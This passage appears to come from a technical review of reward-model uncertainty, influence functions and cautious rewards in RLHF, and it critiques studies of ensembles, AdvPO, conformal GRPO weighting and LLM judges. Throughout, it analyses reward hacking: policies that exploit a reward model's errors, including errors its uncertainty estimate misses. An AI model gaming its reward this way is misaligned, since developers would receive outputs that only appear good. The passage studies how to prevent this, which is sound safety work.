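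An area of 0.80 still implies many false alarms. If the influence values of flipped and unflipped labels follow normal distributions with equal spread, a developer who accepts false alarms on 10% of the correct labels would find about 46% of the flipped ones. Because flipped labels are rare, only about a quarter of the flagged labels would be flipped. Flagging would therefore make human review more efficient, but it would not be accurate enough to justify deleting labels automatically.

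Min and colleagues also looked for errors in the original dataset, where nobody had flipped any labels. Human annotators reviewed the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence on the concise set, along with 100 random pairs:

| | Wrong label | Correct label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

This is strong practical evidence, since a reviewer would find more than three times as many wrong labels for the same effort. The test also uses real labeling errors, which may be less regular than planted ones.

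About 50 trusted pairs were enough for good detection, but they had to match both the suspected bias and the training data. Developers therefore need to suspect a particular bias before they can build a trusted set that exposes it. When Min and colleagues took the trusted pairs from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, the area under the curve fell to 0.62. The experiments flipped fewer than 7% of the labels, so they don't establish how well the method would work if most raters shared the bias.

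The trusted set provides evidence from outside the original labels, which uncertainty estimates lack. In the earlier example of raters who favored flattery, developers could use a few dozen expert labels to find the training pairs that caused the error.

In a simulation, Min and colleagues used the same idea to correct an inexperienced labeler. The simulated expert labeled 432 pairs and the inexperienced labeler 8,218. Both judged responses on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted these qualities differently. Using the influence values to adjust the inexperienced labeler's weights raised agreement with the expert by 15.8 percentage points, while two distance-based methods lowered it. The simulation assumed that both labelers gave each response the same rating on each quality, so it left out the errors in judgment that an inexperienced person would make.

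The calculation is practical for an 8-billion-parameter model. Min and colleagues approximated the inverse Hessian using only products between gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours without compression. They didn't compare their estimates with exact influences, which would take too much computation for a model this large.

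### Removing harmful pairs

If influence functions find bad labels, removing the most harmful pairs should produce a better reward model. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested this in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. To save computation, they removed the original posts, so the reward model could judge how a summary was written but not whether it was accurate. They estimated each pair's average influence on 100 validation pairs, dropped the most harmful ones and retrained the model.

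Removing 10% of the pairs gave the best result, raising accuracy by 1.5 percentage points over training on the full dataset. The gain was not statistically significant, because with 1,000 test pairs and an accuracy near 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points. But the resulting model outperformed models trained after removing 10% of the pairs at random or by gradient similarity, which ignores curvature.

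Gradient similarity was better than influence at finding the most helpful pairs. Removing the 30% it ranked highest reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence reduced it only to about 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters more for finding harmful pairs than for finding helpful ones.

Other results from the experiment don't fit this explanation well. The two methods strongly agreed on which pairs were the most harmful, but removing the pairs chosen by gradient similarity helped no more than removing pairs at random. If both methods remove largely the same pairs, the retrained models should perform similarly, so part of the difference may be noise. The experiment used one small dataset and is weak evidence that pruning improves a reward model.

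Pruning can also be the wrong remedy for unreliable scores. Removing a mislabeled pair corrects the training signal but leaves fewer comparisons of that kind. If the pair was one of the few covering an unusual type of response, relabeling it would preserve that coverage.

### Explaining what a reward model learned

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used influence estimates to trace a fault in a reward model to particular training pairs, then retrained the model to test their explanation. They had originally set out to reduce a reward model's preference for long and heavily formatted answers.

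RM-Bench measures reward models' bias toward elaborate style by pairing correct and incorrect answers in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons and the plainer style in Hard ones. A reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, trained on 74,508 preference pairs, ranked 87.6% of the Easy comparisons correctly but only 42.4% of the Hard ones.

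To find the pairs behind this gap, Wang and colleagues calculated susceptibilities, which are closely related to the Bayesian influence functions of Kreer and colleagues and here estimate how each training pair affects the loss on each part of RM-Bench. If the matrix $\chi$ contains the susceptibilities of all training pairs and $d\mu$ is the desired change in the benchmark losses, the new weights for the training pairs are

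$$\rho = 1 + \alpha\,\chi^{\dagger} d\mu$$

The pseudo-inverse $\chi^\dagger$ gives the smallest reweighting that would produce the desired change, to first order, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. When a weight was negative, the researchers swapped the pair's label and used the weight's absolute value. They then retrained the model on the reweighted data. One version targeted the Easy, Normal and Hard losses, and another targeted these losses separately in each of five subject areas. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five training seeds.

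| | Original | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three targets, accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points, but accuracy on Easy ones fell by almost as much. The model relied less on style without becoming more accurate overall. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the targets and to measure the result, so the gain on it partly reflects that overlap. Both versions lost accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, although the researchers had consulted it when choosing their settings.

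The most informative result was a side effect of using three targets. Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on questions that the model should answer but might refuse for safety reasons. Wang and colleagues suspected that a general shift against length had weakened the training pairs in which raters preferred a full answer to a short refusal. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred response was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset.

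The researchers then retrained the model with the weights of these 2,112 pairs set back to 1. The drop in accuracy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the improvement on Hard comparisons remained. This supports the explanation much better than a list of influential examples would, because changing the suspected pairs changed the behavior as predicted. About a third of the drop remained unexplained. The researchers also had to guess which kind of pair to look for, so the method confirmed their hypothesis but did not produce it.

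The weights also worked for related models. The researchers used them to retrain Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, without calculating any new susceptibilities, and Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 and 13.6 points. It rose by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the estimated influence therefore reflects properties of the data that matter for more than one model. Reusing the weights avoids repeating the original calculation, which took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs.

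The susceptibilities describe how benchmark behavior responds to the training pairs, and the reweighted model still gives each response a single score, so none of this measures uncertainty. An explanation can help a developer repair a known fault, but cautious training requires a way to flag responses whose faults nobody has noticed yet.

### Choosing policy outputs to relabel

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, combined uncertainty and influence to choose which responses should get new labels, aiming to keep the reward model accurate as training changes the policy. They trained a policy against the average score of three reward models with separate low-rank adapters, and saved the responses it produced.

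The researchers first kept the half of the responses with the highest variance across the three scores. They then kept the half of these with the largest estimated influence on a validation set, which left 25% of the original responses. The influence estimate compares gradients across training checkpoints and uses no Hessian. GPT-4 then rated the selected responses from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to each reward model's scale and fine-tuned the models to match them.

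With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma as the base, the refined reward model reached 69.3% accuracy on helpfulness comparisons and 68.5% on harmlessness comparisons, while the best baselines reached 66.8% and 66.1%. It also did better than the baselines on the chat and safety parts of RewardBench, but not on reasoning, possibly because the selected responses included few reasoning tasks.

The main accuracy figures probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers took the validation set for the influence calculation from the test sets. The method therefore favored responses whose gradients resembled those of the preferred test responses. The RewardBench results are less exposed to this problem. In an ablation that measured trained policies, both filters together worked better than random selection or either filter alone, but the influence filter still used the same validation data.

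Sun and colleagues found a benefit from selection and Gleave and Irving did not, perhaps partly because the candidates came from different sources. Gleave and Irving chose among existing pairs of summaries, which may all have been about equally informative. Responses from a policy in training vary more in how well the data support them, so there are larger differences for an uncertainty estimate to detect. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also differ in their labels, models and tests.

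Even if uncertainty estimates clearly helped choose which responses to relabel, that would be indirect evidence that high uncertainty indicates a bad score. A new label can be informative because the old score was wrong or because the response resembles many others that the policy will produce. To separate these effects, researchers could compare each score's variance with its distance from the new rating, both on random responses and on those the filters selected.

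### Held-out pairs and high-scoring responses

Held-out pairs are an easier test than the responses that policy training finds. Researchers usually draw them from the same source as the training data, so their features and labels tend to follow the same patterns. Pan and colleagues report better calibration with their conformal method on three preference datasets, but they calibrate its intervals on data from the training distribution. Benchmarks such as RewardBench add some variety, but their responses were not chosen for scoring highly on the reward model under test. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary pairs can disagree about which response is best.

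An uncertainty estimate that does well on held-out data can still be inadequate under best-of-n selection. Suppose a reward model badly overrates 2% of ordinary responses and scores them above all the others. An uncertainty estimate flags 90% of the overrated responses, and the developer discards everything it flags. This would look excellent on held-out data, since only about 0.2% of all responses are both overrated and unflagged. The table shows how often best-of-n would still select an overrated response if 0.2% of the candidates were overrated and unflagged.

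| Candidates | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 28% | 3% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 86% |

The detector helps a lot with 16 candidates but only a little with 1,000, because a larger search is more likely to find an error the detector misses. These rare errors barely affect a correlation or an area under the ROC curve, since both average over all responses.

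If the reward includes an uncertainty penalty, a policy trained with reinforcement learning can raise its reward by finding responses with high scores and low estimated uncertainty. It can therefore exploit errors in the uncertainty estimate as well as errors in the score. Tests on held-out pairs do not involve this pressure, because the responses existed before anyone computed the estimate.

A more demanding test would take the highest-scoring responses from a policy at several stages of training, collect fresh human labels for them and check whether uncertainty is higher for the overrated ones. The sample should include responses with low uncertainty, because a policy trained with an uncertainty penalty would still exploit scoring errors there. Researchers would need to repeat the test for policies trained with that penalty, because they produce different responses from policies trained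 on the score alone.

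## Training experiments with cautious rewards

To test a cautious reward, researchers optimize against it and against the plain reward, then measure quality with a separate judge. The two most important baselines are a plain reward with a well-chosen KL penalty, or a well-chosen $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling, and the plain average of the same reward models, since averaging already cancels some of their errors. Many experiments lack at least one of these baselines.

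Best-of-n can only select from responses that the original policy produces, whereas reinforcement learning can make a very rare response the usual one. A method that works for best-of-n may therefore fail in reinforcement learning.

### Ensembles in best-of-n

Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five reward models on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model, which also scored the results. The reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. All members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same 46,000 comparisons. They differed only in the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data, both set by the random seed. In many of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

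Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models, choosing among up to 12,500 responses per prompt, improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Choosing responses by the lowest member's score, or by the average minus a multiple of the variance, produced no overoptimization. Choosing by the plain average produced overoptimization when labels were noisy. The following table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each ensemble's final response beat a single reward model's, with 25% of labels flipped.

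| Member size | Optimization | Average | Lowest score | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7 | 58.8 | 61.3 |
| 44 million | Best-of-n | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3 | 71.2 | 73.8 |
| 7 million | Reinforcement learning | 50.8 | 57.9 | 59.0 |
| 44 million | Reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| 1.3 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.2 | 62.9 | 63.1 |

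In best-of-n, the plain average accounts for most of the benefit. The variance penalty adds between 0.4 and 3.6 points to it.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of labels from a gold model. They compared ensembles of five reward models that differed only in fine-tuning seed with ensembles of five whose members also came from separate pretraining runs. A larger language model, fine-tuned on the same preference data, judged the responses. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the selected response beat one from the original policy. The reward models had 3 billion parameters, and $n$ was 64 for Reddit summaries and 32 for assistant replies.

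| Reward | Summaries | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, average | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, average minus one standard deviation | 87.2 | 78.8 |
| Pretraining seeds, average | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Pretraining seeds, average minus one standard deviation | 89.5 | 79.7 |
| Pretraining seeds, lowest score | 88.3 | 79.2 |

On summaries, varying the pretraining seed more than doubled the benefit of an ensemble. The cautious rules beat the average only on summaries scored by smaller reward models, and they did slightly worse than the average on assistant replies. With 220-million-parameter reward models, for example, subtracting a standard deviation raised the pretraining ensemble's win rate on summaries from 72.1% to 73.1%.

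The scores of the selected summaries suggest why pretraining matters. As $n$ rose from 1 to 64, the score a 3-billion-parameter model gave its chosen summary rose by 2.21 points. Scores for the same summaries rose by 1.96 points from models with the same pretraining and by 1.68 points from models with different pretraining. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore reveals an overestimate of 0.25 points, less than half of the 0.53 points revealed by changing the pretraining seed.

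### Ensembles in reinforcement learning

Coste and colleagues also trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model with noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially reduced the policy's final quality.

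For their main comparison, Coste and colleagues chose the KL coefficient that gave each method its best final gold score, which was fair to the baselines. With noisy labels, the best coefficient was 0.1 for the plain average and 0.01 for the other methods. Developers without a gold model would find it harder to choose the best coefficient.

Caution mattered more here than in best-of-n. The variance penalty beat the average by about 3 points with 44-million-parameter members, and by 7 to 8 points with the smaller and larger ones. One explanation is that a single member that badly overrates a response can still raise its average. Under noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the average, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty. The evidence for better responses is the gold scores rather than the low variance, because the penalty directly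 rewards the policy for keeping variance low.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with several KL coefficients for each method and ran each one roughly to convergence. This sweep can separate the benefit of an ensemble from that of a good KL penalty. The table shows the judge's average score for assistant replies when the reward models had 220 million parameters and the ensembles used the plain average.

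| KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds | Pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The pretraining ensemble leads the single model by 1.57 points at the weakest KL penalty, but by 0.32 when each method uses its best coefficient. Testing every method at that weakest penalty would therefore overstate the ensemble's advantage about fivefold. The remaining gain is still useful, since tuning the KL penalty alone didn't achieve it.

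Subtracting a standard deviation did not consistently improve scores over using the average alone. At the best coefficients, it raised the fine-tuning ensemble's score from 1.50 to 1.59 but lowered the pretraining ensemble's from 1.75 to 1.70.

For the largest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues added a second judge, a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on the preference data. Reinforcement learning showed more overoptimization under this judge than under the fine-tuned one. A judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models can share their errors and so overrate a policy that exploits them.

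The two studies differ more in emphasis than in findings. Both found that ensembles beat single models and that reinforcement learning can still overoptimize against an ensemble. Coste and colleagues' setup probably suited ensembles better, because randomly flipped labels don't consistently favor any kind of response, whereas human raters can share a preference for long or confidently worded ones. The models in both studies are small by current standards, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current systems.

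### Errors that every member shares

To find out what the ensembles missed, Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the trained policies' outputs differed sharply from the preference data. They found several:

- About half of the assistant replies took the form of a list, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the data.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied much longer passages from the original post. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
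- When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, which made them harder to fault but less informative.

These changes appeared with both pretraining ensembles and their individual members. The list format is an especially clear case of extrapolation, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies.

A simple calculation shows why subtracting a standard deviation may not stop such a drift. Suppose every member adds points in proportion to a feature $x$, such as length, with weights that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.2. The average score is then $x$ and its standard deviation is $0.2x$, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves

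$$x - 0.2x = 0.8x$$

The policy can still raise its reward without limit by increasing $x$. It can also raise the lowest member's score without limit if every member's weight is positive. A variance penalty can limit the reward because the variance grows with the square of $x$. With a penalty of 0.5 times the variance, the reward is $x - 0.02x^2$, which peaks at $x = 25$. The penalty can therefore stop the drift unless the members agree exactly, but the more closely they agree, the further the policy drifts first.

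Adding ensemble members doesn't solve this problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that averaging more reward models brings the policy closer to the one that true rewards would produce, but the proof requires unbiased models.

### Why training finds confident errors

A policy trained with an uncertainty penalty can still get high rewards for wrong responses if their estimated uncertainty is low, because the penalty only slightly reduces their inflated scores. This can happen even if the policy has no information about how uncertainty is estimated, because reinforcement learning makes high-reward responses more frequent.

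Suppose all of a policy's responses have a true value of 0, but the reward model gives 2% of them a score of 3 and the rest a score of 0. The estimated standard deviation is 3 for 90% of the overrated responses and 0.2 for all other responses. The cautious reward subtracts one standard deviation from the score. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective gives the following shares.

| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Overrated responses, plain score | Overrated responses, cautious reward | Share of these with high uncertainty |
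|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 90% |
| 1 | 29% | 6% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 46% | 3% |
| 0.25 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | under 0.1% |

At $\beta = 1$ the penalty prevents most of the damage. At $\beta = 0.5$ it still helps, but the uncertainty estimate identifies only 3% of the overrated responses instead of 90%. Each response has the same estimate in every row, but the confident errors have become about 400 times as likely relative to ordinary responses.

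Low average uncertainty at the end of training can mean that the policy avoided the reward model's errors or that it found errors where the uncertainty estimate is low. Distinguishing the two requires judging output quality independently of the reward model.

### Bayesian reward models in best-of-n

Yang and colleagues tested whether a Laplace approximation over adapter weights could reduce overoptimization. Their setup resembled Coste and colleagues', with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and 1,000 prompts with 12,500 responses to each. The reward models had only 70 million parameters.

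An extreme case from reinforcement learning shows the failure that cautious rewards are meant to prevent. The prompt asked for a company that gives back to its community. After long training against a plain reward model, the policy's answer ended in a string of phrases about ensuring "quality and quality". The reward model scored the answer 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9.

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score of responses chosen by a single reward model eventually fell as $n$ increased. Subtracting a multiple of either the Laplace standard deviation or the variance from the reward improved the gold score considerably. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance penalty may have done slightly better, especially at smaller $n$.

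Yang and colleagues also tested the plain average of an ensemble, which did much better than a single model. Giving each member its own Laplace estimate and subtracting the combined uncertainty improved the result further, which is evidence that the Bayesian estimate adds something to averaging. Their formula for the combined uncertainty leaves out disagreement among the members, so the further gain must come from the members' Laplace estimates. The comparison doesn't show whether penalizing disagreement would have worked as well.

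Best-of-n doesn't require tuning a KL coefficient, because every method can be compared at the same $n$. However, Yang and colleagues report gold scores for a range of penalty strengths, and developers would have to choose a strength without seeing those scores. Yang and colleagues also mention a benefit in reinforcement learning in their conclusion, but their experiments cover only best-of-n.

### From curiosity to caution

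Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, turned the exploration bonus used in curiosity-driven reinforcement learning into a penalty. Usually, a network learns to predict some feature of the situations an agent encounters. Large prediction errors indicate an unfamiliar situation, and the agent earns a bonus for visiting it.

They took the hidden features $T(x,y)$ that a frozen reward model computes at one of its layers, and trained a second network $P$ to predict them. The training examples were the policy's own ordinary answers to problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. The method needs no new labels. The cautious score of a new response is

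$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\big\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\big\|^2$$

Yu and colleagues use the prediction error, which measures how unusual a response is for the policy, as a proxy for how unusual it is for the reward model. If the reward model's training data came from another source, a response could be typical of the policy but poorly represented in that data.

They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and measured true quality by whether the final answer was correct. They tested values of $n$ from 1 to 512 on GSM8K and on two harder problem sets the predictor had not seen, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, which includes reasoning outside mathematics. The table gives the best accuracy over all values of $n$, then the accuracy at $n = 512$, both in percent.

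| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at $n = 512$ by 9.6 points. Developers could also avoid overoptimization by drawing fewer responses, so a fairer comparison uses the best $n$ with the penalty and the best $n$ without it. The gain was then 3.3 points. The penalty also makes the choice of $n$ much less important, which helps when developers can't measure true quality.

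On the harder problems, selecting responses by the penalty alone, without the reward model's score, worked best. This method picks the most familiar response, meaning the one with the most predictable features. It did better than choosing at random, which is equivalent to $n = 1$ and had an accuracy of at most 17.3% on BIG-Bench Hard. This is evidence that familiarity predicted correctness on these tasks. If the penalty had also been good at identifying which of the reward model's scores to trust, combining it with the score should have worked at least as well as using it alone.

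Answer format probably explains part of the gain. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first among 1,000 responses, even though it ignored the required format for the final answer. The penalty moved that solution to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted solution from 976th to first. Familiar format is a useful signal on such benchmarks but would be less useful for essays or advice.

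Predicting the reward model's features worked better than predicting those of a random network, the usual approach in this kind of exploration. With the best weighting, accuracy at $n = 512$ was 81.0% with reward-model features and 74.9% with random ones. A lightweight predictor reached a higher final accuracy than a full-size one (82.2% versus 80.2%), even though its prediction error was about twice as large. A very capable predictor may also predict the features of unfamiliar responses well, so that its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

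Yu and colleagues also prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting. Responses are normally distributed feature vectors, and the true reward depends only on a small set of familiar directions. The learned reward is right about those directions but also gives weight to others. If the variance is equal in every direction, $\theta^*$ contains the true weights and $\delta$ contains the mistaken ones, ordinary best-of-n achieves the following share of the best possible gain:

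$$\frac{\|\theta^*\|}{\sqrt{\|\theta^*\|^2+\|\delta\|^2}}$$

If the mistaken weights are as large as the true ones, this share is 71%. A penalty on the unfamiliar directions brings it close to 100% as $n$ grows. The setting assumes that unfamiliar features never make a response better, so caution does no harm, and it doesn't reproduce the decline in the experiments, because a constant share of a growing gain still grows.

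The main experiments include no ensembles, so they don't show whether a simple ensemble average would work as well. They also don't use reinforcement learning, where a policy could learn to produce responses that are overrated and have easily predictable features.

### An adversarial confidence region

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, trained policies with PPO, using uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model. With $e(x,y)$ for the last layer's features, they define the uncertainty as

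$$b\,\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i \big(e_{i,w}e_{i,w}^\top + e_{i,l}e_{i,l}^\top\big)$$

where $e_{i,w}$ and $e_{i,l}$ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses in pair $i$, and $b$ sets the size of the region. Developers can compute $M^{-1}$ before training the policy, so each new estimate takes little computation.

This resembles the Bayesian linear head, but $M$ uses individual responses instead of the differences within pairs, so it can miss gaps in the comparisons, as distance measures can. If both responses in each of 40 pairs have a value of 1 on some feature, and $\lambda = 1$, the feature's entry in $M$ is 81, and a new response with a value of 3 has an uncertainty of only $0.33b$. If $M$ used the differences, which are all 0 for this feature, the uncertainty would be $3b$.

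Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvPO, doesn't penalize each response separately. It considers all reward weights $\phi$ that are close enough to the fitted weights $\hat\phi$, and trains the policy against the ones that make it look worst relative to a set of reference responses. If $g$ is the policy's average feature vector minus that of the reference responses, the worst weights are

$$\phi = \hat\phi - b\,\frac{M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}}$$

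As the policy drifts in a poorly covered direction, the reward for that direction falls. For example, if $M = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$, $b = 1$ and $g = (1, 0.5)$, the method lowers the weight of the well-covered first feature by 0.02 and that of the poorly covered second feature by 0.98. A response with a value of 2 on the second feature then loses 1.96 points, while one with a value of −1 gains 0.98 because it moves against the drift. A separate penalty for each response would lower the reward of both.

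This is the lower confidence bound from Zhu and colleagues' theory, with the average reference response as the fixed vector and a different measure of coverage. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately.

Their first experiments used a reward model and a policy with 7 billion parameters each and a gold model with 13 billion. They flipped 30% of the labels. During ordinary PPO training, they recorded the uncertainty of the policy's responses and the gap between the learned and gold scores. The table shows the correlation between the uncertainty and the gap.

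| Uncertainty estimate | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of one 7-billion-parameter model | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Three 7-billion-parameter models | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Three 3-billion-parameter models | 0.79 | −0.59 |

This test is more relevant than one on held-out pairs, because the responses came from a policy in training. But both quantities tend to rise as training proceeds, so they can be highly correlated over time even if the uncertainty doesn't show which responses in a batch are overrated. Gleave and Irving found much weaker correlations when they looked at individual comparisons.

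Ordinary PPO overoptimized in this setting, while AdvPO kept the gold score high and stayed close to the original policy. Both ran with a KL coefficient of zero to provoke severe overoptimization, so the result shows that AdvPO is better than no protection but doesn't show whether it is better than a well-chosen KL penalty.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on human preferences and fixed the KL coefficient at 0.05. GPT-4 compared the final policies' responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. When its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people voted. The table shows AdvPO's win and loss percentages on 200 assistant prompts and 100 posts to summarize.

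| Opponent | Replies: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| Last-layer penalty on each response | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| Variance penalty from three 7-billion-parameter models | 29.3 / 21.9 | 60 / 33 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

The reference responses probably account for much of the improvement on summaries. Giving them to ordinary PPO reduces AdvPO's lead from 57 points to 16, and with so few posts, a gap of at least 16 points would arise by chance about one time in ten. AdvPO without the reference responses loses to the full method about as heavily as PPO without them does. For assistant replies, the reference responses were of uneven quality, and every lead in the table is smaller than for summaries.

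The uncertainty estimate also helped when Zhang and colleagues used it as a simple penalty on each response. That version beat ordinary PPO 50% to 30% on summaries and 33.5% to 27.0% on replies, though the gap on replies is small enough to be due to chance.

The selection of final policies probably favored AdvPO. The final PPO policy was the version with the highest learned reward on validation prompts, which can select an overoptimized policy. The final AdvPO policy was a version with high reward whose uncertainty was not continuously rising. Applying the same uncertainty check to PPO would have shown how much of the gain comes from stopping at the right time. The reported comparison also lacks the two main baselines, a sweep of KL coefficients and the plain average of an ensemble.

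### Conformal weights in group-based training

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws several responses to each prompt and compares their scores. If the scores in a group have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, response $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. One badly overrated response can therefore affect the whole group. Pan and colleagues give an example with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A wordy response full of buzzwords scores 20, a helpful one scores 8, and the group mean is 9. Their advantages are 1.66 and −0.15 respectively, so training discourages the helpful response.

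Pan and colleagues propose giving less weight to scores with wide conformal intervals. They convert the width of each interval into a noise variance $s_i^2$ and subtract the group's average noise variance from $\sigma^2$ to estimate the variance due to real differences in quality, $\sigma_q^2$. The new advantage is

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+s_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma_q}$$

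Suppose the other two responses score 5 and 3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the wordy response and 1 for the others. Then $\sigma^2 = 43.5$, the average noise variance is 25.75 and $\sigma_q^2 = 17.75$. The wordy response's advantage falls to 0.39, but the helpful response's advantage changes from −0.15 to −0.22, so training discourages it slightly more, because the method still computes $\mu$ from the unweighted scores. Weighting the mean by the same reliability factors would lower it to about 6.1, which is below the helpful response's score.

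The conversion from width to variance also needs correcting. Pan and colleagues divide the full width of the 90% interval by 1.645, but for a normal distribution that interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the center, so their noise variance is four times too large. If the average noise variance then exceeds the variance of the scores, $\sigma_q^2$ falls to a tiny constant and the whole group has almost no effect on training.

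Although the paper's abstract reports less reward hacking, its experiments involve no policy training. Pan and colleagues tested how well the reward model predicts ratings in three existing datasets. They kept the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals and measured how much of the variance in ratings the predictions explained. The conformal method explained 54%, 79% and 98.5% on the three datasets. A deep ensemble explained 40%, 63% and 88%, and the strongest competing methods 53%, 77% and 95.5%.

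These scores depend on both how accurate each method's predictions are and how well it ranks uncertainty, so they don't isolate the quality of the intervals. They also come from fixed responses rather than a policy in training, which Pan and colleagues leave to future work. Tests of policy training would need to compare the method with ordinary GRPO at several KL coefficients and with GRPO that uses an ensemble's average score as the reward.

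## Language models as graders, and what developers report

Developers can prompt a general-purpose language model to grade responses instead of training a reward model. The prompt contains the user's request, one or two responses, and instructions, often with a rubric that lists what to check. The model writes a verdict or a set of scores, usually after reasoning. Its output includes no standard deviation, so developers have to infer the model's uncertainty from other signals.

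Written judgments don't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports on policies trained against 4-billion-parameter judges. When the judge had been trained for the task and reasoned before answering, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points and then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with the policy at step 460. A policy trained against an off-the-shelf judge of the same size had a lower peak but was still at 542 at that step. In a separate experiment, the judge that was most accurate on fixed comparisons was not the best one to train against.

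### Four signals of uncertainty

The first signal is the probability of the verdict itself. For a judge that answers yes or no, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calculates it from the model's next-token distribution $q$ at the position of the verdict:

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{\sum_{v\in \text{YES}} q(v)}{\sum_{v\in \text{YES}} q(v)+\sum_{v\in \text{NO}} q(v)}$$

The sums cover the different tokens that express each verdict. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.5, "yes" 0.1 and "No" 0.2, the result is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A sampled verdict would keep only the word "yes". With a numerical rubric, developers can average the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities.

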